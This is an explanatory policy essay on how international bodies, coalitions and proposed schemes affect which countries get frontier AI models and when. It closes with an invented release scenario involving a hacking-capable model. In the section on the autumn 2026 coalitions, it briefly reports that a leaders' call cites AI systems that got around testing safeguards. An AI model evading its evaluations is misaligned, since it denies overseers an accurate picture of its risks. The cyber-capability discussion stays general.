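No international body can tell a developer which country gets a new model first, or require a release everywhere on the same day. Governments compare test methods, meet at summits and sign declarations, but none of this seems to have changed when any country got a model. Several proposals would go further, but most need the consent of the developer's home government, which in 2026 was usually the United States.

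### The institutes' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The AI Security Institute says the network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. India has an AI safety institute but is not a member.

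The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers topics including how to choose tests, how to get a model to perform at its best, and how to make two evaluators' results comparable. This is useful groundwork, because Kenya can't rely on a British result without knowing how the British got it. But the guidance isn't binding, and no member has to test a model on another's behalf.

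The American centre announced in February that it would keep advocating for US interests in the network (NIST, 2026). Every government does this in international meetings, but it matters more here because most of the models that the other nine members want to test come from American companies.

### The UN and the summits

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose yearly report can inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is a global dialogue open to all member states, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Chad has the same standing as Japan in the dialogue, which is rare in AI diplomacy. But a yearly report comes too late to guide the release of a model that open-weight competitors may soon match. The panel could help more by describing in advance which abilities call for caution.

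The AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and were most recently held in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027. The summits produce voluntary declarations. The promise most relevant to release dates came from Seoul in 2024, where sixteen companies promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Each company judges its own compliance, and the limits concern the model rather than the country that receives it. Stronger promises would probably need agreement from both Washington and Beijing, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that this is unlikely soon.

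### Pax Silica and the US-China dialogue

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and computing that AI needs. Its early members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. In June 2026 The National asked the department whether the government's new restrictions on AI models contradicted the coalition's purpose. A representative replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was based on that understanding.

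Pax Silica's members got no priority. Customers in Tokyo and London lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June along with everyone else. The group could become a list of countries that get American models first, since it already brings together governments that the United States trusts with its technology. Such a list would reward alignment with the United States, so a member with weak hospitals and no testers would get models before a well-prepared outsider.

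The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. They planned another exchange by November. The terms they announced didn't cover who gets a model when. The channel could still help other countries if the two governments passed on warnings, but they haven't publicly promised to do so.

### The coalitions of autumn 2026

On 21 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Finland and Norway led the initiative. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent AI systems that got around testing safeguards. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that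 leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting in late October and that experts from interested countries will now discuss possible international mechanisms.

President Macron then gathered about 50 politicians, company leaders and researchers in Paris and online on 9 November (his account is in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)). The meeting produced the Paris Call, which ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings and a way to shut down a system that goes wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

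The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to AI that is "widely available to all", but sets no date for that access. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French safety group, that the call lacks enforcement power.

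| Body | Who belongs | What it can bind members to | Known effect on a release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing; it publishes guidance | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Nothing; reports and discussion | None |
| AI summits | Governments and companies, varying by summit | Voluntary promises | None attributed to a summit |
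| Pax Silica | United States and selected partners | Cooperation on supply chains | None; members also lost access in June |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | An incident channel and further talks | None |
| Finnish-Norwegian initiative | 21 countries and the European Commission at the start | Nothing yet | None |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Voluntary promises | None |

### Relying on another country's tests

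Testing the same model separately in many countries would waste money, so a country without testers could use results from elsewhere, much as drug regulators use the WHO's assessments.

Besides a verdict that the model is safe, Corvia, for instance, would need to know which version the testers examined, whether the filters were on, how many attempts they made and how they scored the answers. Other details should stay secret. According to AISI, Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as data on weapons and hacking or ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them, because the answers could end up in the next model's training data.

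The French institute advises testers with limited resources to start with the decision their work should inform and ask which results would change that decision. This is good advice for Corvia too, because its response team and education ministry need different results.

The country that runs the test pays for it, and sharing the result costs little more. Corvia therefore gets most of the benefit of the £66 million Britain spends each year for free, but it has no say in the budget or in which models Britain tests.

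The arrangement fails if the testers can't get the model, as reportedly happened to the British with Mythos 5.1. One possible answer is to place outside evaluators inside the company. Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops, with freedom to publish what they find, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Hungary has proposed to other EU governments that external evaluators be placed in AI laboratories, UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports. But the June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a similar order would also exclude a Kenyan evaluator working in San Francisco.

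Two governments can also agree to share more information with each other. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers said they would explore sharing testing methods and knowledge of what advanced models can do, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway doesn't belong to the institutes' network, so this sharing could help it a lot. The statement includes no promise that Norway will hear about a dangerous model before its release.

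### Guarantees against sudden withdrawal

Countries that depend on a foreign service have lost it before, and *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. Nearly four years later, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Because the first decision was a company's own and the second followed a government request, a guarantee of access that binds only companies or only governments leaves a large gap.

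Woodward and Rogoyski propose guarantees like those that countries already negotiate for energy and defence supplies. They would have four parts, and the shutdown of June 2026 shows what each could do:

- **Published criteria for restriction.** Foreign customers would have known what kind of weakness could lead to an order.
- **Advance consultation.** Allied governments would have had a call before the order took effect, and could have warned their hospitals and banks.
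- **Exemptions for allies.** A British response team could have kept Mythos 5 while officials examined the safeguards.
- **Remedies.** Customers could have claimed compensation or had a right to buy a substitute.

Consultation would require the supplier's government to share some of its reasons, which may be based on secret intelligence. The buyer's government would have to say which essential services run on the model, and that list would show an attacker what to target. Each government would need to trust the other with this information.

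The supplier mostly gives up freedom of action, and it will want something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski mention limits on technology cooperation with China as one likely demand. They suggest that buyers bargain with their own strengths, such as the Dutch company ASML's lead in the machines that make advanced chips. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to lobby for guarantees. Corvia has no strength comparable to ASML, so it would probably have to join a larger group or go without a guarantee.

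A guarantee must also let a developer withdraw a dangerous model. The simplest test of whether a withdrawal is allowed is whether the supplier's own citizens lose the model too. The June order would have failed that test because its terms applied only to foreigners, even though Americans also lost access in practice. There will still be an exception for emergencies, which the supplier's government will declare. The most realistic guarantee may therefore be a modest one that lets the government suspend the newest model at once but requires it to leave the previous one running for, say, 90 days. This is evidently workable, since some organisations kept Mythos Preview through the June shutdown.

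### Early access for countries with few defenders

On 22 June, cyber security officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months and urged defenders to use it. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) describes the statement as light on details. The timing was also awkward, because an American order had kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for the previous ten days.

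Woodward and Rogoyski, who have allied states in mind, want schemes that let cyber agencies, operators of essential services and incident responders keep their access even when general access stops. The same idea could apply to Corvia, whose four-person team would never come first if access were ordered by market size or alliance. The developer would reserve access for the national response team of every willing country, regardless of how many people an attack could affect.

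Running the model would be fairly cheap. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it tested in July, so a thousand such runs would cost $85,000. Staff would cost far more, since Corvia's team would need someone to run the searches and several others to fix the problems they found. Developers could pay for the model, as Anthropic has done for its partners and OpenAI has pledged to do through Daybreak, and richer governments could lend engineers.

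Corvia's team, like the EU's cybersecurity agency, might reveal weak points to the developer. Contracts could limit what the developer keeps, and an independent auditor could check that it complies. Even so, Corvia might reasonably start with its land registry and leave out its army's systems.

If an interior ministry poses as a response team to spy on journalists, the developer should refuse it an account, explain why, and offer the account to a hospital network or a trusted regional body instead. The developer's government can also object to an applicant, as American officials could when they review applicants for Anthropic's least restricted tier. If it does, scan results are a poor but useful substitute for an account.

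### Regional testing centres

Ten neighbouring countries could share a team of 20 AI testers, which would have too little work in one small country. At the American centre's estimated cost of $350,000 per technical employee, the team would cost $7 million a year, or $700,000 per country if split equally, excluding computing costs. Salaries in Nairobi or Accra would be lower. Members could pay according to income, with help from development banks.

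A regional centre would test what distant institutes neglect, such as safeguards in local languages and fraud on mobile-money systems. It would need developers to give it access to their models, and banks and police to share real cases, including ones they would rather not discuss. Kenya already belongs to the institutes' network and helped with its multilingual tests, so an East African centre would have some experience to build on.

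Nobody has built a regional testing centre quite like this, but countries do share expensive computers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite European joint supercomputing and a supercomputer set up in India in 2026 with American chips and money from the United Arab Emirates. One risk of sharing is that whoever supplies the chips or the building has influence over the users. A regional centre could also fail because members pay late or the host fills the posts with its own citizens. If developers refuse access to their models, the centre can still test open-weight models, which would be worthwhile on its own.

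### Bargaining together

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry to match America's or China's, are stronger when they act together. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that ten countries each provide 1% of a developer's profit, and that meeting their common demand for local testing would cost the developer 3% of its profit. If one country insists alone, the developer will probably withdraw its product, because leaving that country costs only 1%. If all ten insist, leaving costs 10%, so the developer will probably comply. The demand can still succeed with four countries, but if only two remain, the developer will leave.

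The members would have to show one another the terms they have been offered, even where a developer has asked for confidentiality. Otherwise the developer can promise each of them special treatment. The group needs hardly any money, but its members risk losing the product if their bluff fails, and a ministry that already depends on the model will find that hard to accept.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the September call as a promising sign that these countries are building the networks they need. The signatories include democracies such as Canada and Australia, as well as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has also called for coalitions of like-minded countries. Britain did not sign, although it has a stronger testing institute than any of the signatories.

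Britain may be cautious because a public quarrel could end its institute's access to American models. When such groups fail, it is usually because the member with the most to offer already has a private deal to protect. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined Macron's meeting, but Britain was not among the six countries on BetaKit's list.

Burnham wants to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the idea but argues that it needs both the United States and China. The G20 includes both, along with India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so it would bring together countries that supply frontier models and countries that wait for them. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a rule it dislikes.

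### An invented release

A combined scheme could work like this. A developer in Arden has trained Heron, a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Arden, Belmar, Corvia and 17 other countries have agreed in advance to take part in the scheme.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The developer announces general release for 1 May and gives Heron to three institutes: Arden's, Belmar's and a regional centre that Corvia shares |
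| 12 February | The institutes publish a joint summary and send the sensitive findings to governments |
| 15 February | Response teams in every willing country get the unfiltered model for work on their own systems |
| 15 April | Last day to ask for an extension |
| 1 May | The filtered version opens in all 20 countries |

Each institute assigns six testers for six weeks. At $350,000 a year each, the 18 testers cost about $730,000, or about $36,000 for each of the 20 countries. The developer pays this into a common fund, and the institutes choose their own staff so that the developer can't pick friendly testers.

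The testers find that unfiltered Heron completes a simulated network attack in five of ten attempts. The public filters stop 198 of 200 harmful requests in Arden's language but only 160 of 200 in Corvian. People outside Corvia can also write in Corvian, so under the scheme this failure would delay the release for everybody. The developer hires Corvian speakers, improves the filters and resubmits them to the regional centre in March. The filters now stop 196 of 200 requests in Corvian, which meets the agreed standard, so the release date does not change.

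Corvia's response team, with two engineers on loan from Belmar, spends the spring searching the land registry and the hospitals' booking system for serious flaws. It finds nine, and the contractors repair seven by May. The last two need another month. Corvia can't use the two unrepaired flaws as a reason to keep Heron out, because most attackers will be abroad.

The scheme allows an extension on only two grounds:

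- **For all countries:** the filters fail the agreed test on an ability that endangers people across borders, or a severe flaw in widely used software still has no repair. A majority of the testing institutes can extend the wait by 30 days, and can do so twice.
- **For one country:** its government identifies a harm that depends on people using the model there, and publishes its reasons. The wait can last up to 60 days.

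A shortage of chips, a trade dispute or a ministry's failure to answer a letter doesn't count as a reason to delay release. A developer that runs short of chips has to say so and share what it has by a published rule.

In April Corvia's health ministry finds that Heron often gives the wrong dose of a malaria drug when people ask in Corvian. This is a good reason for a local delay, since most of the patients are in Corvia. The ministry asks for 30 days. The developer offers to block questions about doses until 31 May and open everything else on time, and the ministry accepts. Corvians get nearly all of Heron on the same day as people in Arden.

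### Two ways the release could go wrong

Suppose that on 5 January Arden's government changes its mind and forbids foreigners to test Heron. The developer has to obey. Belmar and Corvia then have only Arden's report of the test results, and Arden has an interest in selling the model. They can accept the report or refuse to admit Heron until another institute has tested it. If they refuse, Arden's customers get Heron on 1 May and everyone else waits. The scheme can discourage Arden from banning foreign testers, but it can't prevent a ban.

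Suppose instead that on 10 March a company outside the scheme publishes an open-weight model as good at hacking as Heron. Waiting until May would then do little to protect anyone. The institutes should open the unfiltered Heron to hospitals and banks as well as response teams, and allow the general release as soon as the filters pass. The developer shouldn't decide alone whether the new model matches Heron, because it will be tempted to say that every new rival does. The institutes could make that judgement in about a week, since the British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release.

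Competition can also break the scheme earlier. A developer that waits four months may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each will want the others to wait too. But rivals that agree on a date among themselves may break competition law. Constantin reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked Washington to mediate or narrowly permit talks between competitors about safety. If governments grant such a waiver, it should cover only published safety dates. Otherwise, companies allowed to discuss when to launch in Corvia could agree to launch there last.

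### What exists and what doesn't

| Part of the scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Exists, voluntary | The network's first guidance |
| Joint tests by several institutes | Exists, case by case | The British and American test of Kimi K3 |
| Foreign institutes' right to test before release | Only proposed | Britain tests by agreement |
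| Public summaries of results | Promised, no timetable | The directory planned under the Paris Call |
| Early access for response teams in all willing countries | Partly exists, on the developer's terms | Anthropic's verification programme |
| Regional testing centre | Only proposed | Shared supercomputers |
| Same general release date for all members | Only proposed | None |
| Agreed grounds for a longer wait | Only proposed | None |
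| Guarantee against withdrawal | Only proposed | None |

Some of the missing parts depend more on the American government than others. Foreign testing before release and a guarantee against withdrawal would both require it to give up some control, but for much of 2026 it moved towards taking more. A developer could on its own announce a common release date and publish its grounds for extending the wait, though an export order would override them. Corvia and its neighbours can hire a few testers, download the best open-weight model and find out how it behaves in their own languages without anyone's permission.
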